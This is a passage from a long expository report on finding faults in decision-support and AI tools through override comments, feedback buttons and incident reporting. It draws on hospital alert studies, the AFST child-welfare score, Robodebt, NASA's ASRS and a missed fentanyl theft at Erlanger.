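A nurse can't disagree with an alert that never appears, so a hospital needs other ways to find alerts that fail to fire. It can create test patient records that should trigger each alert and run them after every software change. It can also count how often each alert fires and investigate sudden drops.

A similar check on a risk score would track how often each input is zero. The AFST's fault seems to have been present from the start, so a chart of daily changes might have looked normal. Comparing the live inputs with the historical data used to build the model would have been a better test. To use invented figures, if 40 percent of families in the historical data had an earlier report but only 25 percent did on the live system, someone should have looked at the queries. A computer could run this comparison every night because it requires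 no judgment about any family.

Staff tend not to question a wrong score that matches their own view, so reviewing only overrides would miss these errors. Auditors can check for them by drawing a random sample of cases in which staff followed the score, recalculating each score, and giving each file to a reviewer who hasn't seen the score or the decision.

Some disparities become visible only across thousands of cases. While the AFST's fault was active, staff screened in referrals involving Black children about 3.5 points more often than those involving white children with the same displayed score. This gap, which could be mistaken for bias among staff, shrank to about 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, once Cheng and Chouldechova accounted for errors in the displayed scores. They found that the scores were more often too high for white children, and that the fault tended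 to make Black children's scores too low.

Cheng and Chouldechova found this pattern using 12,019 referrals. No screener could have seen it from their own cases alone. An agency should regularly compare score errors and overrides across racial groups, and check the score errors first. Otherwise it may send staff to bias training when it needs to fix a database query.

### Retraining a model on overrides

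It is risky for developers to treat overrides as corrections and retrain the model on them, as the AFST fault shows. Staff overrode 43 percent of the wrong mandatory labels and 34 percent of all mandatory labels. If one label in ten was wrong, about seven in eight overrides were of correctly calculated labels, and a model retrained on them would learn to treat those labels as errors.

Retraining the model would also have been a mistake, because the fault lay in the queries. A model adjusted to compensate for false zeros would have given bad scores as soon as someone fixed the queries. Developers should therefore rule out input errors before they change a model.

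Recorded outcomes can be misleading because some harm goes unrecorded. In the example with 1,000 families, a model trained on the agency's records would estimate a 2 percent risk of harm for families like the 250, when the true figure might be 8 percent. It would give such families lower scores, staff would investigate fewer of them, and more of the harm would go unrecorded. The records used for the next round of training would then appear to confirm the low scores.

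Agencies can safely use an override to help retrain a model if three conditions hold. First, the staff member must have doubted the predicted risk, because an override based on a recent visit or a staff shortage is not evidence about the prediction's accuracy. Second, someone must have confirmed the error from other evidence, such as a corrected record or an outcome that the agency would have learned about whatever staff decided. Third, the training data must also include cases in which staff followed the score, checked in the same way, or the model will learn only from disputed cases.

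Overrides that don't meet these conditions can still help developers find possible errors in the model. If many of them mention relatives who have moved out, the developer can test whether scores for such families are too high and, if so, add a field for who lives in the home. Before releasing the new model, the developer should compare it with the old one on recent cases that neither was trained on, separately for each racial group. The comparison should use confirmed outcomes, because a model that matches staff decisions more often may be reproducing their mistakes.

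## Override comments and feedback buttons

Many hospital systems let users type a few words when they override an alert. A developer can't tell what to look for from the override alone, and these comments sometimes contain the missing detail. But hospitals keep them mainly for audits, and the people who maintain the alerts may never read them.

### Cranky comments in Boston

At Partners HealthCare, a group of hospitals in Boston, a student reviewing alert overrides happened to notice that some of the comments sounded angry. Several of the alerts that prompted them were broken, and these discoveries accounted for five of the 68 malfunctions that Wright and colleagues later sorted by cause. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) then tested whether a hospital could find malfunctions by looking for such comments systematically.

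One faulty rule warned doctors when a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors objected that their patients had normal results. The rule misfired whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (a damaged blood sample) where the software expected a number. After the repair, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

The researchers took all the alerts of this type that users saw between May 2015 and March 2017. They came from 282 rules, of which 120 had at least ten comments, for a total of 36,369. Aaron read up to 50 randomly chosen comments per rule, 4,868 altogether, and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. Each rule then received one of three labels:

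- **Broken:** at least once, the alert fired when the rule's stated logic said it shouldn't.
- **Not broken, but could be improved:** the rule followed its logic, but at least once that logic left out an important fact in the chart. For example, a reminder to test blood levels of cyclosporine also fired for patients who used the drug only as eye drops and didn't need the test.
- **Not broken:** the review found neither problem.

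A second researcher checked every label, and the two discussed any disagreements. They labelled 62 rules broken, 13 improvable and 45 sound. The broken and improvable rules together make 75 with a malfunction, which is 62.5 percent of the 120 reviewed and 26.6 percent of all 282. The paper's abstract gives the latter figure as 26 percent.

The true share of faulty rules was probably higher, because nobody investigated the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments. But a rule counted as "broken" if it misfired even once, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of all alerts were wrong.

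### Three ways to rank the rules

A hospital that can't read every comment needs to know which rules to check first. Aaron and colleagues tried three methods, each of which scored every rule from 0 to 1.

The simplest was comment frequency, the number of comments divided by the number of times the alert fired.

The second measure used a list of words, phrases and punctuation that suggested irritation. The researchers searched the comments for a few of these, added others they noticed in the results, and removed any that matched too many calm comments. A rule's score was the share of its comments that matched the list.

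The third was a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. Aaron marked ten comments from each rule as worth investigating or not, without opening any charts. The program then learned how often each word, and each pair of neighbouring words, appeared in the two groups. For a new comment containing the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, it calculates for each group *g*

P(*g*) × P(*w*₁ | *g*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *g*)

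and chooses the group with the larger result. Here P(*g*) is the share of labelled comments in the group, and P(*w* | *g*) is how often the word appears in that group's comments.

Suppose 40 percent of the labelled comments were worth investigating. "Wrong" appears in 10 percent of those and 1 percent of the others, while "patient" appears in 20 percent of both. For the comment "wrong patient", the program calculates 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008 for the first group and 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0012 for the second. It flags the comment because the first number is larger. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as occurring independently. A rule's score was the share of its comments that the program flagged.

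The table shows how many of the highest-ranked rules had a malfunction, counting both broken and improvable rules. The last column gives the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

| Ranking method | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| Comment frequency | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
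| Irritated words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

Counting comments was no better than chance at finding faulty rules, perhaps because users also write comments to explain a patient's circumstances. The classifier found only one more faulty rule in its top 20 than the word list did, and it needed about 1,200 labelled comments for training. Partners, the hospital group, abandoned the classifier and began sending its alert team a daily email of comments with the cranky ones highlighted. Comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read all of them.

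The researchers built and tested the word list on comments from one organisation, so it might work less well at another hospital. They also found the faults by reading comments, so they would have counted a broken rule as sound if its users wrote nothing informative. But comments can expose a rule that has been broken since it was introduced, whereas monitoring for changes in how often an alert fires would miss it.

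### Comments and smiling faces

Partners, which later became Mass General Brigham, built a second feedback channel alongside its override comments. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mass General Brigham and Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville put small smiling, neutral and frowning faces on every alert. Clicking a face opens a window for a comment. The link carries the details of the alert and the patient, so the user doesn't have to type them.

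| | Override comments | Comments through the faces |
|---|---|---|
| Number received | 623,270 | 2,639 |
| When the team sees them | In an email the next day | Immediately |
| Who else can see them | Most users of the health record | Nobody through the health record, which doesn't store them |
| Main weakness | Many are notes about the patient | Few people leave them |

According to the paper's abstract, these comments arrived over 30 months, but the stated dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41 months. The two systems showed about 47 million alerts in that time. Users left roughly 13 override comments for every 1,000 alerts, but only one comment through the faces for every 18,000.

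Rubins and colleagues found that comments left through the face buttons were more useful on average than override comments, because users knew they were giving feedback. Mass General Brigham recorded 6,028 clicks on the faces, but about two-thirds had no comment. Those clicks didn't help the team, because it couldn't tell whether the user disliked the alert or the whole record system.

Four examples show how the comments helped the team fix alerts. The most urgent involved an alert for patients on monoamine oxidase inhibitors, drugs that can interact with anaesthetics. While documenting the alert, staff changed its rule so that it fired for every adult, which made it easier to take a screenshot. Someone then accidentally moved this version into live use. Users complained through the face buttons within minutes of clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours of the mistake, by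 which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two a day. The IT help desk also received the complaint, but its report reached the team much later.

A single override comment led to the second repair. An alert warned that a patient having heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker in the previous 24 hours, and a user commented that the patient had received one. The chart showed two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the rule's list. After the team added it, the alert fired 97 percent less often. Aaron and colleagues had also found carvedilol missing from a different rule.

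The third case involved a set of eight sepsis alerts. Users complained constantly that their patients didn't have sepsis and that they couldn't see why the alerts were firing. The team decided the main problem was the missing explanation, so it added each patient's risk factors, vital signs and test results to the alert. Clinicians apparently preferred the new version, but it fired just as often. The change didn't establish whether users were right that their patients didn't have sepsis, so a team that receives such complaints should also check the alert's accuracy.

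In the last case, an alert prompted doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" whenever the record lacked one. A user at a small community hospital said the alert was unhelpful. The team that followed up with the user learned that this hospital didn't assign patients to primary teams, so the alert fired for every patient. The hospital's leaders agreed to switch it off there.

Rubins and colleagues chose the cases they describe as illustrations and didn't count how many comments led to a repair, so the study can't show how many comments staff have to read for each repair. The team at Mass General Brigham spent about an hour each working day on override comments, plus up to 30 minutes checking charts. Based on the dates in the paper, about 440 comments came in per working day, which leaves about eight seconds of that hour for each one.

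The comment box also created risks. Some users typed their passwords into it, so the team built a filter to remove passwords. Others left messages for colleagues, such as notes that a patient's implant was safe for an MRI scan. The staff doing the scans never received these notes.

### When nobody writes anything useful

Comments are much less helpful in some hospitals. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Doctors had to choose a reason from a menu, then saw an optional prompt to type one. They entered text for 13,461 overrides, about 0.3 percent, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh", so about one override in 1,000 came with a usable comment.

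The menu of override reasons added little information. Doctors chose "no overridden reason selected" for 38 percent of overrides and "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision, for another 43 percent. Doctors treating inpatients saw more than three alerts for every drug they ordered, so it's understandable that few stopped to write comments.

The alert log was more informative than the comments. Duplicate-drug warnings made up 80 percent of all alerts, and a doctor who prescribed one dose of warfarin as tablets of different strengths could trigger several. Analysts could find and fix this kind of problem without comments from staff.

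Even a few comments can help when an alert is new and someone reads them all. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times and left 98 comments. One comment was just "x", but in another a doctor complained of not having met the patient yet. The alert appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart, which the researchers came to see as a major design problem. Doctors also chose "remind me next visit", which didn't require a reason, 182 times. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have used this option as a workaround.

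### Feedback on predictive and generative tools

Aaron and colleagues studied only alerts that follow fixed rules. Rubins and colleagues excluded predictive models because neither hospital system had built a way to collect comparable feedback on them.

Developers have since added feedback buttons to other kinds of tool. PACS-AI, a platform for running AI models on medical images, asks the person reading the scan to agree or disagree with the model, and a negative rating opens a fixed list of reasons. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), 41 of 140 negative ratings cited a missed finding, 33 a disputed measurement and 19 the wrong image series or side of the body. The platform also logs the model's version, inputs and outputs, so a developer can reconstruct what happened. This is a good model for a feedback form when staff can check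 the output, as a clinician can by looking at the scan, but a call screener can't check whether a child will be removed from home in two years.

More of this research covers generative tools, which write text such as summaries of patient records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that answers doctors' questions at a Brussels hospital. In a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, users rated 5.8 percent of answers. After the hospital offered the assistant to everyone, 1,028 people used it over five months and rated fewer than 1 percent. The researchers suspect that the pilot volunteers were unusually keen and knew they were being watched. An agency that tests a feedback button with volunteers should expect a similar drop.

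The Brussels comments still exposed an error in how the hospital's software had indexed pathology results. Doctors complained that the assistant left things out, and one noticed that it seemed to read imaging reports but not pathology reports.

Ratings can be misleading without the comments. One Brussels doctor gave a thumbs-up to an answer and then wrote that it had described an eye operation incorrectly. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) found that some of the ten San Diego doctors testing a tool that summarises patients' notes also rated a summary positively but criticised it in writing. Their comments mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or incorrect information five times. The true difference may be larger, because omissions are harder to notice.

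A lack of feedback is also an unreliable sign of quality. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), a study of feedback on software that drafts notes from patients' visits, points out that doctors may simply correct an error without reporting it. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) tried to make up for sparse feedback by training a model on it to predict which answers users would reject. The model had an AUC of 0.719 on later feedback, but only 1.6 percent of users gave any. It may therefore have learned what annoys people who leave ratings, and could miss errors that don't annoy anyone.

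Language models can also help with reading override comments. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 and two doctors separately summarised 3,919 comments about eight Vanderbilt alerts. Five specialists, who didn't know the source of each summary, rated GPT-4's as more complete (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and equally accurate. The researchers estimated that summarising a year's comments on 195 alerts would cost about eight dollars. But nobody tested whether the summaries led to repairs, and a summary of the main reasons could easily omit the one comment about carvedilol.

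One of those eight alerts, the closest of these examples to a risk score, reported a high early-warning score in a child. Staff often wrote that the medical team already knew or that the child was stable. These comments explain why staff didn't need the alert, but don't show that the score was wrong. A few staff wrote that the child's emotional state was affecting the vital signs, which a developer could investigate.

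### How much of this works for a risk score

When a doctor comments that a patient already takes a beta blocker, an analyst can check this by comparing the chart with the rule. An analyst can't check a complaint that a risk score is "too high" in the same way, but can test more specific comments such as "the uncle moved out" or "I ran it twice and got 14, then 7." Comments should therefore help analysts find wrong records, missing facts, and scores that are unstable or late, but they can't show whether the model overestimates risk for a whole group of families.

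The ranking methods are less useful to a child-welfare agency, because they compare rules with each other and the agency may have only one model. It can instead group comments by subject, such as relatives who have moved out, and look for clusters after each software change. The word list also depends on people being rude, and an Allegheny supervisor who fears being accused of not using the tool will probably choose blander words than the Boston doctor who told an alert "you are stupid".

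Override comments also miss the wrong scores that staff accepted, so an agency needs a feedback link on every score.

### A procedure for a hotline

The following procedure adapts the hospital methods to a tool like the AFST. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

Next to every score, the screen should ask one optional question: "What do you know about this case that the score seems to miss or get wrong?" Above the box, four choices make sorting easier:

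- A person or record is wrong
- Something important is missing
- The score came late, changed or didn't appear
- The score seems fair, but I decided differently for another reason

The last choice separates doubts about the prediction from overrides made for other reasons, such as a recent visit. A note under the box should say who reads the comments and when, and warn staff that the comments don't reach the investigator. Staff should still phone a supervisor about a child in danger.

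The software should attach the context automatically. US certification rules for health-record software offer a starting list. According to *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024), users must be able to give feedback on "evidence-based" decision support, and the record must include at least the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. *Decision support interventions* (2025) adds that authorised staff must be able to export this data in a machine-readable format. For a risk score, the record also needs to include the number displayed, any default, the model version and a saved copy of the inputs.

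An analyst who can rerun the score and someone who has worked on the hotline should both read every comment each working day. This is a small job. Allegheny received about 32 general protective services referrals a day in 2017, so if staff commented on one in ten, there would be about three comments a day. A large hospital could use a word list to choose which comments to read first, and also read a random sample of the rest. Language models are better used for monthly summaries, after people have read the original comments.

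The people who read the comments need to know who wrote them so they can reply. Apart from that, the agency should protect comments as it would research interviews and promise this in writing, including that it won't use them in performance reviews.

Every comment needs a recorded outcome. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that linked each piece of feedback to an investigation record and sorted the results into six categories. Five of these categories would suit a hotline.

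| Outcome | Example | What the sender hears |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement made | A duplicate record hid earlier reports | What was wrong, and the corrected score |
| More information needed | "Score is off" | A specific question, by phone if possible |
| Working as designed | A screener thinks benefits raise the score | How the tool works, and whether the score still looks wrong for another reason |
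| New feature needed | The tool can't record who lives in the home | Who will decide, and by what date |
| Longer investigation | The score changes between runs | When to expect the next update |

A person should reply within two working days, even if only to say what will happen next. Some of Allegheny's staff gave up on feedback after silence or replies that told them why they were wrong, so the final answer should say what the analyst checked and admit any fault. For the invented referral that included an uncle who may have moved out, it might read:

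> Thank you for your comment about the uncle. We reran the score without him and it fell from 17 to 9. We couldn't confirm when he moved, but the tool counts everyone on the referral, even people who live elsewhere. We have had four similar comments this month. The policy manager will decide by 30 March whether to change this, and I'll let you know what she says.

The agency can then judge the channel by how well it responds.

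| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | Median working days until a person answers | It leaves out comments that nobody has answered, so list those separately |
| Share resolved | Comments with a final answer within 30 days, divided by all comments received | Staff can raise it by closing difficult comments as "working as designed" |
| Share that led to a change | Comments that led to a repair or a new rule, divided by all comments received | One fault can produce many comments |
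| Comments per 1,000 scores | Comments received, divided by scores shown, times 1,000 | A fall may mean fewer faults or that staff have given up |

If 40 comments arrive in March and 30 get a final answer within 30 days, 75 percent are resolved. This rate doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so if 28 of the 30 were "working as designed", someone outside the team should review a few of them. Senders should also be able to reopen a comment if the answer missed their point.

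The agency should keep publishing its override rate but shouldn't set a target for it. Managers could meet a target by switching off useful warnings or pressing staff to comply. The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the tool's logic. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic that warned when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and the dashboards couldn't show why. Technical staff found no error in the logic or recent change to it. Interviews with people from the site showed that the increase came around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

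## Incident reports, escalation and legal duties

A comment box is enough when the people who read the comments can fix the fault. A concern has to go further if the fault affects other offices or has hurt someone, or if the complaint is about the managers who would read it.

### One pager, then the whole hospital

One Sunday at about 10 p.m., a nurse in Pennsylvania noticed that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She sent it a test page, which didn't arrive, then tested every other nurse's pager on the unit. None of them worked. She posted a colleague at the central monitor to watch the patients and checked with the nursing supervisor. The alarms had failed throughout the hospital, but no other unit had noticed. According to the Patient Safety Authority (2025), the state agency that collects hospitals' safety reports, the alarms were working again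 by 12.30 a.m.

The nurse had to find out how far the fault reached, keep the patients safe in the meantime and tell someone who could fix it. She could do this without knowing why the pagers had failed. A screener who gets a 14 and then a 7 for the same referral can start by asking a colleague to run a different referral twice, to see how far the fault reaches. Then she needs to know whom to tell. This table suggests a route, to which an agency would add names and phone numbers.

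| What the staff member has seen | Whom to tell | When |
|---|---|---|
| A child or patient may be in danger now | The supervisor or clinician in charge | Immediately, before writing a report |
| A fault that may affect other cases | Someone with the authority to switch the tool off | The same day |
| A comment that nobody answered, or an answer that missed the point | A named manager outside the team that runs the tool | Once the promised reply is overdue |
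| A tool that may be unlawful, or managers who may be hiding a fault | An outside body, such as an inspector general or ombudsman | At any time, without asking a manager first |

Few staff will ever need the last row, but without it a warning can stop at the head of an organisation, as one did in Australia.

### What staff warned about in Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme for recovering welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their income. *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's taskforce findings dates it from July 2015 to November 2019. The Canberra Times explains that the government compared the income people had reported with an average of their annual pay from tax records, then left them to prove that any resulting debt was wrong. The scheme raised debts instead of advising a person who made the decision, so it was not a decision-support tool, but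 frontline staff still saw its errors.

Averaging misstates fortnightly income when someone's income changes during the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed.

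Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, emailed the head of her department, Kathryn Campbell, in early 2017. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her warning of "a very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts. Taylor feared that others were misleading Campbell about the robodebt scheme. She also alleged that the agency was effectively "stealing" from its customers, according to the Northern Daily Leader. She left in July 2017, and the scheme continued for more than two years after that.

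The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. According to the Northern Daily Leader's summary of its findings, Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them, and more interested in whether critical media interviews might give the department a line it could use.

Other frontline staff sent the commission anonymous submissions because they feared repercussions. Johnson (2023) reports that, according to these submissions, staff and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. The submissions suggest that Taylor was not alone, but they are weaker evidence than Taylor's email because the inquiry received them late and nobody could question the writers in public.

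Her department had at least one other chance to find the problem. In February 2017, Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, began a report on the accuracy of the tax data, including its error rates. The commission considered the report of limited use because the data supplied to Data61 contained an accidental error. Even an accurate report might have missed Taylor's point, because averaging can produce a false debt from a correct annual figure.

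The Public Service Commission's taskforce later found that 12 officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The New Daily (2024) reports that Campbell's 12 breaches included responding inadequately to whistleblowers' complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme.

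The Royal Commission recommended "genuine and receptive" consultation with frontline staff during the design of new programmes, according to the Goulburn Post. That would help with faults that staff can foresee, but Taylor's warning came after the scheme had started. The commission also urged the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, which fits her case better. A better reporting form would not have helped her, because her warning had already reached the top of her department and needed investigation by someone who was not responsible for the scheme.

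### How pilots report mistakes to NASA

American aviation has had an independent recipient for such reports since 1976. In 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same instruction, started to descend and barely missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own crews, but other airlines didn't hear about the incident. According to AOPA's *Secret is safe*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, did hear about it but said it hadn't known what to do with the information.

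The FAA started a reporting programme in April 1975, then decided that NASA should receive the raw reports instead. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that NASA could keep the people involved anonymous, so more of them would report. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and ground staff can all report events they saw or took part in.

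NASA's analysts remove anything that identifies a person or company. They then return the top strip of the form to the sender as proof of filing and destroy the original, as Boldmethod describes. The remaining account goes into a database that analysts search for dangerous patterns.

The FAA promises not to use the report itself in any disciplinary action, according to NASA (2021). AVweb's *ASRS* explains that filing within ten days can also give the sender immunity from penalties for certain violations. If a pilot accidentally strays from her assigned altitude, the FAA may learn of this from radar and record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she filed in time and meets the other conditions. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations.

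The system's director, Linda Connell, told the NBAA (2012), a business aviation association, that NASA had received a million reports in 36 years without breaching anyone's confidentiality. She also credited the reports with producing the "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. Connell was describing her own programme, but pilots kept using it, and the total had passed 1.3 million reports by May 2017, according to NASA (2017).

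### What healthcare has copied for AI

The railroads' close-call system copies nearly all of this, including NASA's role. Channels for reporting AI problems in healthcare have copied less. In August 2026, ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, extended its Problem Reporting Network to AI errors and near misses. The network is free, confidential and independent of both hospitals and manufacturers. ECRI investigates every report, tells the sender what it found, and warns manufacturers and regulators of serious hazards. This is better than many internal channels, where staff may hear nothing. But ECRI can't grant immunity, so a hospital could still discipline a nurse over the event she reported. The network covers only healthcare, so a call screener can't use it.

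Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, has kept its reports inside the organisation. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) reports that Duke is adding a flag to its safety-report form for events that involved an algorithm. Duke has also opened an inbox for problems that aren't safety events, and reviewers who understand both AI and clinical work help with investigations. Internal reviewers can check the tool's records quickly, but they are poorly placed to handle complaints about the managers who bought it.

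MedStar Health, another hospital group, also lets staff report AI problems through its safety system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human-factors centre, called this "a weak solution" because staff often don't connect a problem with the AI behind it. For example, a nurse who reads a faulty summary may not know that software wrote it. Pilots rarely have this difficulty, since a pilot who descends too early generally knows what happened.

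### 180,000 reports a year and no mention of AI

A general reporting system may reveal little about AI. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for American veterans, use two AI chat tools for clinical work, such as drafting notes. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) reports that the department's inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched its safety-report system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year.

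The tools had very likely caused some errors, but the reporting system had no category for AI, and the VA couldn't identify which records the tools had helped to write. A safety manager might also classify a report by what happened to the patient and never mention the software. In 2025, the VA's patient-safety centre asked the agency that shares the system to add AI to the list of causes, but got no formal decision. After the inspectors raised the matter, the VA planned to add a category and train staff to report AI-related events by April 2027.

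Pennsylvania's system contains some reports that mention AI. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) examined a limited sample of them, but the published summary doesn't give the number. Most described AI that detected a problem or was used to try to prevent one, for example by finding something on a scan that a person had missed. Very few listed AI as a cause. In one of those, a new program produced so many notifications that staff were reportedly late to notice an urgent finding.

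The sample probably over-represents mistakes that software caught, because staff may not know when it has caused one. The Patient Safety Authority now asks reporters to write "AI" and the product's name in their accounts. This takes little effort and makes reports easier to find, but staff must know which of their tools use AI.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a larger set of reports. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 823 AI devices with 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may simply have reported more diligently. Nobody knows how often hospitals and patients used each device, so the counts can't be turned into error rates.

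Many reports also lacked basic facts, and the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The reports were sometimes misleading even when complete. Two were labelled "death", but neither account linked the death to the device. A remote heart-monitoring platform would have ranked near the bottom by number of reports because it had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

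Recalls also suggest that reports miss problems. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2 percent of the AI devices the FDA cleared between 1995 and July 2023 had a reported adverse event, while manufacturers or the FDA recalled 5.8 percent. This is weak evidence, because some recalls may have followed a manufacturer's own tests.

ECRI has also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31 percent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent weren't sure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and selective to show how common such errors are, but the share who weren't sure is striking, because hospitals rely on these people to recognise incidents.

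### Three harmed children and 600 wrong scores

An incident form usually asks what happened, when, and who was hurt. These questions suit a single event such as a patient's fall, but a faulty risk score may slightly alter hundreds of decisions and cause no visible harm in most of them.

Suppose a fault lowers the score for 5 percent of a hotline's 12,000 referrals in a year, or 600 families. Staff screen out 60 families they would otherwise have investigated, and children in three of those families later come to harm. Each case looks like an ordinary bad outcome, because some low-scoring children come to harm even when the tool works properly. The three cases may also involve different screeners and be months apart. The agency might receive three incident reports that don't mention the score, and none about the other 597 families.

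A report form that covers a single case also can't show that a predicted probability is wrong, because that takes outcomes from a group of similar cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80 percent chance of a disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 of them have it.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose a review modelled on the meetings where surgeons discuss cases that went badly. Staff would describe the clinical facts, the tool's output, what a safe output would have been, and any actual or potential harm. Investigators would then add the tool's version, its logs and the source of its data, and record anything missing as a problem to fix. Each review would end with an action, a person responsible for it and a deadline.

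There is little evidence that the method works. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 judgments, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. The cases also concerned drug recommendations, for which a clinician can usually say what the safe output was. A call screener can't say that for a risk score, so a hotline's form should reuse the question from its comment box.

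A form for scoring tools also needs a box for "no known harm", so that staff can report a fault before anyone is hurt. *From model failure to system harm* recommends recording whether the problem has happened before and, where possible, how many cases were exposed to it. Staff can say from memory whether they have seen the problem before, but an analyst should take the number of cases from the log. That number shows whether four complaints came from 50 cases or 5,000. The agency should also let an analyst open an incident when a group of comments or a routine check points to a fault, even if no single case looks serious.

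### The fentanyl theft at Erlanger

Erlanger Baroness Hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used a program called Sentri7 to detect staff stealing drugs. Such software compares records from electronic medicine cabinets with patients' charts and flags drugs that are unaccounted for. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* reports that a nurse anaesthetist began taking leftover fentanyl in March 2025. He took it once or twice a week at first and daily by June.

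At the end of June, colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake on duty. He failed a drug test and the hospital fired him. According to a state nursing board order, a hospital audit then found about five times when Sentri7 hadn't flagged missing drugs, and other inconsistencies that it should have flagged. At one theft a week, he would have stolen drugs at least a dozen times by the end of June. The public account doesn't explain why the audit linked only about five thefts to missing alerts.

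The colleagues who raised the alarm had noticed an impaired nurse, not a faulty program, so they would have had no reason to report Sentri7.

The cause remains disputed. The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at the hospital. Wolters Kluwer, which sells the program, wouldn't answer questions about Erlanger but said it remained "confident in our software". One of its executives, speaking generally, said the program has no learning phase because the company trains it on nine to 12 months of a new hospital's past data.

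Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspected user error, since detecting stolen leftovers is "the most basics of basics" for such software. Jacob Smith, who runs drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, suggested that these programs work less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently. The program's settings and input data from those months might show who was right, but neither the hospital nor the company has published them.

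An earlier study doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers tested the software on two years of records from ten hospitals, and it found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. The lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. The study also couldn't show how many thieves the software missed, because it only looked for people the hospitals had already caught.

No rule required Erlanger or Wolters Kluwer to report the failure. Hospitals must tell the Drug Enforcement Administration about lost or stolen drugs, but those reports are confidential and need not mention the software. The case became public only because Tennessee routinely publishes disciplinary orders against nurses. Like TWA's crews in 1974, other hospitals that use Sentri7 could not count on being told about a problem found elsewhere.

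### What American rules require

Several federal rules touch on failures like these, but each has a large gap.

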